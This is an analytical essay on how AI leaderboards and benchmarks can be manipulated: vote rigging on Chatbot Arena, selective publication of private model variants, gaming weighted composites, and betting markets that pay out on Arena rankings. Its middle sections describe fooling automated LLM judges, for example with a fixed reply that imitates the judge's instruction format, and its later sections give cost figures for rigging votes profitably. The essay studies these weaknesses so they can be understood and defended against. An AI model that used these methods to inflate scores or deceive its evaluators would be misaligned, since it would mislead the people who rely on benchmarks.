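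Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, describe an attacker who, unlike Huang and colleagues' attacker, also votes in contests that don't involve her target. She tries to identify both models in every contest and votes for whichever result helps the target. In one simulation, about 27,000 ordinary new votes raised the model Phi-3-small by one place, while rigged voting raised it by 15. They report that a few hundred rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. However, the models they describe in most detail are small, so these results are less informative about the competition for first place.

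A model's score depends on the scores of the models it has been compared with, so votes on other models can affect it. Suppose model T has been compared only with model D and won half of the votes. Model R has been compared only with model C and won 51%, which puts R 7 points above C. C and D have split 1,000 votes evenly, so their scores are equal, and R scores 7 points above T.

Now somebody adds 50 votes for D over C. C has now won 500 of the 1,050 votes between them, which puts it about 17 points below D. R's score falls with C's, and R ends up about 10 points below T, although nobody has cast a new vote on R or T. On the real leaderboard, each model has been compared with many others, so votes on any one pair have much less influence.

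### Honest votes on chosen questions

The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes could raise some models by as many as 20 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

They also found a method that needs no false votes. Somebody who asks all her questions in a language that a model is unusually good at can vote honestly and still raise the model's overall rank, and Arena would struggle to call any single one of these votes fraudulent. In their simulation, questions in Hungarian moved a model called Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place. Arena might notice a sudden increase in Hungarian questions, but choosing questions by other traits, such as whether they involve math or creativity, also moved models by up to 14 places.

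For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't test any of this on the live site. They estimate that the votes needed grow roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. A gain that takes 2,000 votes in their data might therefore take 100,000 on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes. They expect their results to apply more directly to Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search.

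This scaling may overstate how safe the top of the main leaderboard is. A model's score is hard to move if the model and its closest rivals have many votes, and a new model starts with none. In spring 2026, the two leaders each had fewer votes than the 14,000 for the most-tested model in Fleisig and colleagues' data. The other 5 million votes are mostly on other models, so they don't make a new leader's score much harder to move.

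### Arena's defenses

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with it on defenses. Arena already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users. By the time the paper came out, it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 if the leaderboard had no defenses, with nearly all of the money going to train the program that recognizes the target model's answers. If Arena counted a vote only when the question was new, the attacker would have to prepare the program again for each question, at a cost of about $2.20. Moving the second-ranked model to first place would take 45,000 questions and so cost $99,000. The rule would do less to stop a dishonest developer, who has cheaper ways to recognize its own model's answers.

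Arena can also look for people who vote strangely. An attacker who votes at random whenever her target model is absent soon stands out from ordinary users, but if she follows the published ranking in those contests, she looks much like them. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores and watching for voters who follow the alterations, though honest readers would get the altered scores too.

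Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who copies ordinary voting is hard to detect. No one has published a test of the live site's current defenses.

Since March 2026, Arena has also turned a tenth of ordinary chats with a single model into anonymous contests, and in May it began to include the votes from those contests in its rankings, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The extra votes make scores harder to move, but users favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena added terms to the scoring formula to correct for both biases.

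In June 2026, Arena opened a leaderboard for AI agents that uses both votes and signs such as whether people download the files a model produces. This should make false votes less effective, but it makes the ranking depend more on how Arena defines each sign. On October 12, Arena changed how it identifies and counts failed computer commands, and many models' scores shifted although the models had not changed.

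### Llama 4 and the 27 variants

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes how this confused users, who didn't find the model better than several ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version from the one people could use.

Arena's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), described Meta's entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and updated its rules. As far as anyone knows, the votes were genuine, so the entry may have earned its score, but readers took it for the score of the public version.

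Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in March alone, just before the release. They identified these by collecting random contests from the site. Google had 10 private variants between January and March. Arena published scores only for models that the public could use, so a developer could test many variants and reveal only the best one's score. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena and so has a stake in the ranking.

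### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters identical copies of a model whose true score is 1500. Luck with voters makes each copy's score 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. A single copy scores 1500 on average. With two copies, at least one score is too high three times out of four, so the better score averages 1505. With five copies, the best score averages about 1509, even though the model is the same.

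Real scores vary along a bell curve. If s is the standard error of each score, the best of 10 identical copies will score about 1.5s too high on average, the best of 27 about 2s, and the best of 50 about 2.25s. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. With 1,000 votes, s is about 11 points, so the best of 27 copies would score about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes, s is about 6 points, so the best of 50 would score about 14 points too high.

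Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of one of Cohere's models on Arena's live site. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from the difference even if it is due to chance.

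Hays and colleagues compare each extra copy to a lottery ticket. They show that copies can help even when voters behave exactly as the scoring formula assumes and the developer publishes every result, because the developer wants a high rank for its best entry. Copies help most when the model has a reasonable chance of winning but isn't certain to.

On a fixed test, extra variants help less because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants would be equivalent to 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar they are. On Arena, each variant gets its own questions and voters, so there is less reason to expect similar luck.

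Nobody outside a company knows how many variants of a model it tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden tries it would take before chance could explain a published lead. They examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six tests. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to rule out chance even if the developer had tried only one variant. One of the other three leads would also be too small if the developer had tried three variants.

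### How much did private testing help?

Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their fuller discussion. Arena's own simulation found a gain of only about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 that the bell curve suggests.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the larger figures depend on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants would differ. If some variants really are better, the best one deserves a higher score, and Arena thinks helping developers find it is part of a benchmark's purpose. Only the gain from luck is misleading, and it shrinks as new votes come in.

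Arena is right to separate luck from real differences, and its estimate of 11 points for luck is more plausible than 100. But 11 points is still a large advantage when one point separates first and second place. Real differences can also be a problem. As Llama 4 illustrates, a variant can be better at winning votes without being better at the work people want it for, especially if the developer has customized it to please voters.

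Singh and colleagues' other main complaint was that some developers get more data from Arena than others. Developers can learn from the questions that Arena's users ask, and those with more models on the site see more questions. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

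*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested the value of Arena data by comparing a version of a model trained without it to one trained on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble Arena, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this doesn't establish how much a developer would gain with human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI model judges the answers. It also denied favoring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for and that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

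Arena has since adopted some of the researchers' recommendations. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses what went wrong with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score published before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

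But developers can still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. The policy mentions no limit on the number of variants beyond what the site can handle. Singh and colleagues wanted a strict limit, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every result.

Arena labels the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until it has collected enough new votes after the release. The policy doesn't define "enough", but in its 2025 reply Arena proposed 2,000. If a model keeps 3,000 votes from private testing and adds 2,000 new ones, about three fifths of any lead it gained by luck will remain when Arena removes the label.

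## What changes when scores are built from other scores?

A leaderboard that is easy to move can be averaged with others so that each test counts for less. But a developer can still choose which test to work on, and the best choice depends on both the test's weight and how hard it is to raise its score.

### The cheapest test

Suppose a composite combines three tests with these weights and costs:

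| Test | Weight | Cost of one more point on the test | Cost of one more point on the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Science | 30% | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Document reading | 20% | $5,000 | $25,000 |

The last column is the cost of a point on the test divided by the test's weight. Coding counts for half of the composite, but a developer who wants to raise the composite by two points should add ten points on document reading. This costs $50,000, while getting the same gain through coding costs $160,000. If document reading gets harder to improve as the score rises, the developer should switch to coding once another point on document reading costs more than $16,000. Someone who sees only the composite can't distinguish the resulting model from one that improved by two points on every test.

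Adding more tests doesn't necessarily make a composite harder to manipulate. If the publisher gives 10% of the weight to a fourth test on which a point costs $1,000, a point on the composite now costs only $10,000. A model that already scores 85 on the new test can gain at most 15 points on it, or 1.5 on the composite, but that may be enough to change the leader.

### Averages and wins

Some composites count how often a model beats its rivals instead of averaging its scores. Suppose the leader scores 75, 75 and 50 on three tests, and a challenger scores 70, 70 and 40. The challenger's developer then trains it on the answers to the third test, which raises its score on that test to 100. Its average rises from 60 to 80, above the leader's 67, but it still loses to the leader on two of the three tests.

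If the composite counts wins, the developer does better to add six points on each of the first two tests. The challenger then wins two of the three tests, though its average is only 64. Counting wins therefore rewards small gains in close contests, much as a contract with a threshold does, whereas an average rewards large gains wherever there is room for them.

A count of wins also depends on which other models are on the list. The usual version is the mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. Suppose model A beats model B on three tests out of five. B's developer then enters a second model, B2, that scores slightly below B on every test. On three tests the order is A, B, B2, and on the other two it is B, B2, A. A wins six comparisons and B wins seven, so B takes first place although neither A nor B has changed.

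### Bribing the tests

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each test as a voter and the AI models it ranks as candidates. Training a model on a test's questions is then like bribing a voter to move one candidate to the top and leave the others in the same order. Researchers who study elections call this "shift bribery", and their results also apply to benchmarks.

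If a ranking uses the mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly as the number of tests grows.

But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real benchmarks are small. A suite of 24 tests has about 17 million possible subsets, few enough for a computer to try them all. Gordienko and colleagues used standard optimization software to find the exact minimum for two well-known suites. A developer can also settle for a set that costs slightly more than the cheapest one. If the suite uses a plain average and every test costs the same to train on, the cheapest set is easy to find, because the developer can start with the tests that leave the most room for improvement.

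The researchers therefore counted how many tests each model's developer would have to train on to reach first place. They did this for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows the result for the median model.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 tests, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tests, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
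| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as every rival on at least half of the tests.

The mean win rate is much harder to rig than the mean score because training on a test can lift a model's score far above the leader's, but can't lift its win rate far above that of a leader that already beats almost every model. Suppose the leader scores 70 on each of ten tests and an ordinary model scores 50, so the ordinary model is 200 points behind in total. Training on a test raises its score on that test from 50 to 100, so it needs four tests to catch up. Now suppose the leader beats 95% of models on every test and the ordinary model beats 50%. The ordinary model is then 450 percentage points behind in total, and training on a test gains it at most 50, so it needs nine tests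 to catch up.

But the median model is far from the top, and the developers with the most to gain usually have models near the top. On MMLU, 14% of models could reach first place with five tests or fewer under the average. That is three of the 22 models, including the leader, which needs none. Under the mean win rate, only the leader meets that threshold, which is 5% of models. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could do it under the average, 22 under the mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority therefore protected slightly better than the mean win rate among the models closest to the top, the reverse of the result for the median model.

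These counts assume that training on a test raises its score to 100% and leaves every other score unchanged. Gordienko and colleagues point out that the first assumption favors the developer, since leaked questions often help only partly and can make a model worse at other things. The second may work against the developer, because practice on one mathematics test will probably help with another.

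The mean win rate also has the weakness that B's developer exploited by entering a second model. HELM, a project that runs many benchmarks on the same models, originally used the mean win rate. Its new ranking in 2025 used average scores instead, partly because win rates depend on which models are on the list. The change made it harder to manipulate the ranking by entering extra models but, by these figures, made another kind of manipulation easier.

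### How the World Bank moved China up seven places

People who compile an index can manipulate it too. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 economies by averaging their scores on ten topics, such as starting a business and paying taxes. A draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, when the bank was asking its member governments for more capital.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the World Bank and reported in September 2021 that staff, under pressure from leadership, had looked for ways to improve China's rank in the bank's Doing Business index. They considered changing the method, for example by including data from Hong Kong, but instead changed some of China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's overall score rose by less than a point, which moved it up seven places to 78th, the same rank as the year before. Kristalina Georgieva,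 the bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the findings about her role. The bank stopped publishing the index that month.

With ten equally weighted topics, an overall rise of less than one point means the topic scores rose by less than ten points in total. The staff knew the formula and could test different changes before choosing. They didn't have to improve anything in China, so they mainly risked their careers and the bank's reputation.

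### Two AI indices

The company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, four tests count for 15% of the score each, and they cover long business projects, changes to open-source software, scientific research tasks and factual knowledge. Three more count for 10% each, and the other two count for 5% each.

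Some of these tests are composites. The business test, AA-Briefcase, combines separate ratings for task completion, quality of analysis and presentation. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the work, and all three companies have models in the index. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of judges to reduce favoritism towards any one company's models. A gain of 100 rating points on this test adds 0.75 points to the index.

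The company tries to limit training on the tests. It runs a private set of 657 tasks for one test and keeps secret which physics problems count towards another. It dropped 600 knowledge questions because an earlier version had published them. In the software test, an AI agent that looks up the solution gets a zero. But developers can download the tasks of four of the nine tests, and those four make up 40% of the index.

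Artificial Analysis also keeps changing the tests, and went through nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. In October alone it removed four tests, added three, and halved the weight of a test on reading long documents. After that halving, a developer needs twice the gain on that test to raise the index by the same amount. Frequent replacement leaves developers less time to tune a model to any one test, but an unchanged model's score can then differ between versions.

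The research group Epoch AI takes a different approach in its Capabilities Index. It doesn't choose weights by hand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the test separates models near that difficulty. Software estimates all of these from the scores at once. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Two of the tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.08 for the first and 0.21 for the second. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

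These estimates replace the weights, so a developer has to look for different opportunities to manipulate the index. If two tests are equally noisy, an extra point on one moves a model's estimated capability roughly in proportion to that test's α. A point on ARC-AGI would therefore move the estimate about 2.6 times as much as a point on WeirdML. An inflated score also has far more influence when it is one of four, the minimum for entering the index, than when it is one of forty.

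Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests. Epoch runs 13 of them itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for 14, mostly older ones. Epoch says it runs its own tests and collects independent results partly because developers may report only their best results. It also admits that developers can tune models to particular tests, and that makers of open-weight models may do so more aggressively. Epoch stops bots from reading its logs of how models answered, to keep questions and answers out of training data.

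If a model has several scores on the same test, for example because people ran it with different amounts of reasoning, Epoch uses the highest to measure the best the model can do. But some of the difference between runs is luck, so this gives a small advantage to models tested in more ways. Private variants give an advantage on Arena in the same way.

Combining other people's results adds another source of error. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own model rankings with HELM's on 14 benchmarks. The rankings agreed fairly well on ten of them, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the average was only 0.25 on the other four. This was probably because HELM first showed the models worked examples, which taught them how to format their answers. The comparison covered only three models, so the correlations are rough.

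Both indices also include a version of FrontierCode, the software test, so a developer who does well on it moves up in both. This makes it worth spending more on that test than if only one index included it.

### Benchmarks that agree with Arena

A new model may wait weeks for enough Arena votes. Automatic benchmarks are faster because an AI model judges the answers, and their makers have promoted them by showing that they rank models in nearly the same order as Arena. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reported that correcting for the judge's preference for long answers raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The correction mostly helped proprietary models, whose answers were often shorter. This fits the suspicion that makers of open models had been exploiting the judge's preference.

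Later that year, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a program that gave the same reply to every question. Replies that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. But a reply that imitated the format of the judge's instructions confused the judge about what it was comparing. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best real model with a verified score. The program also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, about level with the best verified model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues developed the reply without using the benchmarks' questions.

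A benchmark that agrees closely with Arena can still put a useless program first. Suppose 38 models finish in the same order on both, for a correlation of 1. Adding a program that comes first on the benchmark and last on Arena lowers the correlation only to 0.85. Before anyone enters such a program, the correlation can't reveal this weakness, because it covers only models whose makers were trying to answer the questions.

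Judges were still vulnerable the following year. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. Some open models accepted the words "Thought process:" as an answer in 60% to 90% of cases. Judges that the researchers trained to resist such answers did much better. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) proposes giving the judge two identical answers to see whether it still prefers one, a check that any benchmark could run. The judges in the 2024 and 2025 experiments are now old, so the same tricks may not work on those Artificial Analysis uses.

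Researchers have continued to use Arena as the standard. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) checks its measure against Arena's rankings, with and without Arena's correction for style. If false votes or private variants have distorted those rankings, a benchmark that matches them closely will be distorted in the same way.

### Forecasting scores that depend on market prices

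Benchmark designers can also score forecasts against prediction markets. ForecastBench asks AI systems for the probabilities of future events, and half of its questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. Until one of these questions resolves, a system's error is the squared difference between its forecast and the site's forecast from the day before, according to *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. A system that forecasts 40% when the price is 30 cents has an error of 0.01. If somebody pushes the price to 35 cents, the error falls to 0.0025, although the system's forecast is no better. Once the question resolves, the real outcome replaces the price.

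Prices also affect the results because many of the systems see them before answering. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that several models copied the price. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the highest-ranked model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions and matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

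In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. On market questions, a system from the company Cassi ranked above them for the first time. The institute noted that the comparison requires extrapolation because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024.

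In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) asked how much any of these forecasters had added to the price. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50% would score 50. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without access to the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters beat that by 4.7 points and Cassi's system beat it by 5.7, but three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than copying the price would have.

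Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than "the price they were handed" and that none did significantly better, after allowing for the number of tests. This is weaker evidence against the entries than it seems, because the comparison uses the price on the day the forecasts were due. The price in the instructions was ten days older and less accurate, so an entry that copied it exactly would also have done worse than the newer price.

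The benchmark also uses the newer price to rank people who answered different questions. For each question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If a manipulator distorts prices on the due date, the questions look harder, and everyone who answered them looks better relative to forecasters from other rounds. If the prices are right on average and she pushes each one by five percentage points, the market's expected squared error rises by 0.05², or 0.0025, about half the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

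Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices on Manifold cheaply, but moving the price of a busy Polymarket contract could cost far more. A manipulator's competitors in the same round would also gain as much as she did. Nobody has reported an attempt at this kind of manipulation.

The published index can move a long way without any manipulation. It is

100 × (1 − √(M + s))

where s is the forecaster's average squared error minus the market's on the same questions, and M is the market's average squared error on all the market questions. The superforecasters' s has stayed at −0.0173, because they made their forecasts only once. But M rose from 0.056 in April 2026 to 0.077 in August as harder questions resolved, and their published score fell from 80.3 to 75.6. In April, a score of 76 meant that a forecaster had roughly matched the market. By August, a forecaster had to beat the market by more than the superforecasters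 had in order to score 76.

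## Who gains from moving an AI leaderboard?

A change in an AI ranking can be worth money to bettors, model developers and the company that publishes the ranking. The bettors' stakes are the easiest to measure. In January 2025, Polymarket was already taking bets on which model would lead Arena at the end of the month. Mousterou (2025) recorded odds of 83% for Google's Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT.

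### Contracts on first place

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives the rules for the December 2026 contracts. Polymarket and Kalshi both use Arena's text leaderboard on December 31, with "style control" off. Style control corrects for voters' preference for long and heavily formatted answers, so the contracts pay based on the uncorrected ranking. Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time and pays on a named model, while Polymarket checks at noon and pays on the company that owns the top model.

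On November 24, Google held the first three places, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,539 points, Argon at 1,528 and Neon at 1,523. Someone who had bet on Argon at Kalshi needed it to close an 11-point gap. Someone who had bet against Google at Polymarket needed another company's model to gain at least 16 points. If each model had 12,000 votes, as the leaders did in the spring, closing these gaps would take about 390 extra winning votes for Argon and at least 580 for the other company's model.

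A contract's tie-break rule determines how much someone can gain from a very small change in a score. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* ranks models by "Rank (UB)", under which a model shares first place unless another model's score is higher by more than the margins of error. If two models tie, the one with the higher score wins, so a single point can still decide the contract.

Polymarket picks the winner by rank, breaks ties by score, and breaks any remaining ties by the alphabetical order of the companies' names. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* shows that the January 2026 rules broke ties in score directly by alphabetical order. If Arena had listed Anthropic and Google at 1501 each, Anthropic would have won, so people betting on Anthropic needed only a tie. The rules for the end of the year, in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*, use unrounded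 scores, which makes an exact tie very unlikely.

In Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, every contract settled at No if two models tied under Rank (UB). Suppose the leader is 15 points ahead and each score has a margin of error of six points. Someone who has bet against the leader can win by raising a rival's score by a little over three points, so that the margins overlap and the models tie. That takes about 110 votes, compared with 540 for the rival to overtake the leader.

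Some contracts cover a whole period instead of a single moment. One from Kalshi pays if a company has the top model on any day before the deadline, so raising a model's rank for one day is enough, as with the highest temperature in Paris. Polymarket has a similar contract on the Chinese company Z.ai, and a tie for first place counts. But Polymarket Explorer's *Will Z.ai have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026* shows only $85 in trading by seven people, so nobody could have made much by rigging it.

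Bets on a new model's first score may be the easiest to influence. A Polymarket Explorer page lists four contracts on whether the next Claude Mythos model would debut at 1520, 1530, 1540 or 1550 points, with about $500,000 in combined trading. The model evidently debuted between 1530 and 1540. If a debut score is based on 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, 30 extra winning votes raise it by ten points. The manipulator would have to recognize answers from a model that few people had used, which would be difficult for outsiders but not for the model's developer.

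Kalshi ignores any revision that Arena makes after the contract expires, so the payout stands even if Arena removes false votes the following week. Kalshi can review a result before it pays, but payment is normally due by the next day, so somebody would have to notice the false votes quickly.

### How much money is there to win?

Betting on Arena has shrunk, according to DeFi Rate. Trading in Polymarket's monthly contracts fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's October total was $96,867. By November 24, the November contracts had drawn about $1.95 million on the two sites combined.

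Even these totals overstate what a manipulator could win. According to Accrue, people traded $29.0 million on the January contracts, but about half of that was on Meituan and Mistral, which were never serious contenders. The contract on Google, the winner, drew $1.7 million, or 6% of the total. Anthropic won in February, and its contract drew 17% of that month's total, based on the figures in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February*. If October's winning contract drew between 6% and 17%, it would have had between $250,000 and $720,000 in trading.

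Volume also counts a contract again each time somebody resells it. Open interest, the number of contracts still held, would be a better guide to the prize, but DeFi Rate doesn't report it. The money in open orders gives some idea of how much a newcomer could buy. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025* lists $31.1 million in volume and just under $2 million in open orders. For the June 2026 contracts, PolyGuana's *Which company has best AI model end of June* shows $240,900 in open orders in March, spread over ten companies. Some of those orders were presumably far from the market price.

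### A Reddit user's claim

One Reddit user said he had rigged Arena's votes and made money by betting on the result. Readers who discussed his post put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000, and one said it came from two markets. The user also argued that if he was rigging votes, others must be too, especially companies like Google. Someone posting as a Google employee denied that the company did this.

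According to one reader, the post was taken down at Arena's request. Readers quoted Arena as saying that a Python script would not be enough to beat its defenses, and that someone whose votes it was filtering out might not notice. In the quoted response, Arena also promised a test to show that this kind of attack fails.

Some readers found this unconvincing. One pointed out that the poster had described his method in enough detail for Arena to look for his votes, yet Arena did not say it had found and discarded them. Another thought Arena probably had protections but that the poster might have got around them.

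His story is one anonymous person's unverified report, and we can't tell from his winnings who was right. If each model he backed had an even chance of finishing first without his help, he would win two bets in a row a quarter of the time even if Arena discarded all his votes. People who rig votes and lose their bets also have less reason to write about it on Reddit. Arena could answer the question by identifying his votes and recalculating the ranking without them at the times when the contracts settled.

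If he had instead won by knowing about an unreleased model, that would have been insider trading. The rules in Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena* bar Arena's employees and anyone with important secret information from trading. An ordinary visitor with a script but no such information falls into neither group, though Kalshi's general rule against people trading on events they can influence should cover him.

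Releases matter even more on a leaderboard without voters. Kalshi has a contract on which company will lead the coding average on LiveBench, a benchmark that periodically rewrites its questions so that models can't memorize them. In August 2026, Anthropic led with 85.99 points, and OpenAI's best model had 83.94, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Most of a panel of eight forecasters thought the result could depend on whether OpenAI released a new coding model before the end of the year. An executive could win such a bet by changing the release date, which limits on voting would not prevent.

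### When would rigged votes pay for themselves?

Suppose a manipulator backs a model with 12,000 votes that trails the leader by six points. She needs about 210 useful votes, meaning votes that her model wins and would not otherwise have had. If she spends C on getting them, pays an average price of p per contract and ends up with a probability q of winning, she breaks even with

C / (q − p)

contracts. Say she pays 30 cents and the votes raise her chance from 30% to 80%. Each contract then brings an expected profit of 50 cents.

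Her costs are much less certain, because Arena chooses which models she sees. Her target might appear in one contest in 65, as in Huang and colleagues' simulation, or in up to a third of contests, as Singh and colleagues found for some popular models. The table uses three sets of assumptions.

| Case | Questions per useful vote | Cost per question | Setup | Total cost | Contracts to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
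| Cheap | 3 | $0.01 | $440 | $446 | About 890 |
| Middle | 20 | $0.25 | $440 | $1,490 | About 3,000 |
| Expensive | 65 | $2.45 | None | $33,400 | About 67,000 |

The cheap case assumes that someone uses a script and Arena fails to stop it. The middle case assumes people who earn $15 an hour and spend a minute on each question, and its figure of 20 questions is a guess between the two extremes. The $440 setup cost, mostly for training a program to recognize the target, comes from Huang and colleagues. The expensive case assumes a leaderboard that counts only votes on new questions, and adds the same wages to their figure of $2.20 per question.

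The setup cost could be lower now. Castle repeatedly asked Arena's models how to win on Polymarket and soon noticed that Google's answers tended to begin with "Winning", while Anthropic's were structured differently. The test was small and informal, and Castle points out that nobody knows what moving the live leaderboard would cost today.

The real markets are easily large enough for the trades in the cheap and middle cases. At 30 cents each, 3,000 contracts cost $900. In the middle case, someone who bought 20,000 contracts and drove her average price up to 40 cents would still expect to make about $6,500 after paying for the votes. The Reddit user's reported profit is somewhat larger but not implausible.

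The expensive case would be much harder to finance. DeFi Rate counts each Kalshi contract as a dollar, so 67,000 contracts would be more than two thirds of everything traded there in October. At 30 cents each, they would cost about $20,000, close to Kalshi's "accountability level" of $25,000 per model, above which it can question a trader about her position. Polymarket had more trading, but a purchase that large might raise the price enough to remove the profit.

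All three cases assume that Arena counts her votes. If there is an 80% chance that it detects and removes all of them, her chance of winning rises only from 30% to 40%. Her votes then add 10 cents to the value of each contract instead of 50, so she needs five times as many contracts to break even, about 15,000 in the middle case. She also needs honest voters not to widen the gap in the meantime, and nobody else to rig votes for the leader.

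Betting on a long shot can offer a larger return, but a manipulator may struggle to buy enough contracts. On November 24, Anthropic contracts cost about 1.5 cents on Polymarket. Closing a 16-point gap would take 580 useful votes, or about $3,300 under the middle assumptions. If that raised Anthropic's chance to only 20%, she would need about 18,000 contracts to break even, which would cost $270. The sellers would be risking almost $18,000 to earn that $270, and few traders would do so if they suspected manipulation.

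### What first place is worth to a developer

A developer can profit from the same votes without placing a bet. According to TechCrunch (2026), Arena's ranking influences funding, product launches and publicity. Suppose a company has annual sales of $1 billion, and leading the ranking raises them by 1% for one month. That adds about $830,000 in sales. A bettor who earns 50 cents per contract would need 1.7 million contracts to match it, about 17 times Kalshi's October total. The 1% is illustrative, because the effect of a high rank is hard to separate from that of a good model.

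Developers usually want a higher score for themselves, though a lower one for a rival would also help. They need false votes less than bettors do, because they can enter many variants of a model or train one to give the kind of answer voters like. The evidence that they do this is fairly strong, and the best-documented case is Meta's conduct before the release of Llama 4.

Surge AI, which sells its own evaluations, gives an example of what such tuning can produce. Asked for the time, the Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick replied with a list of options, bold text and emojis but never answered the question. Surge also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Some of those disagreements must be matters of taste, and Surge benefits if people lose confidence in Arena. But if many voters do reward appearance over accuracy, contracts that ignore style control pay out on rankings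 that reflect that preference.

The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, also became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far above the second-best model but did worse when he used it himself. His experience is weak evidence about a model that millions of people use for different tasks, and it doesn't show whether the gap came from tuning or from a difference in taste.

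### Arena's customers

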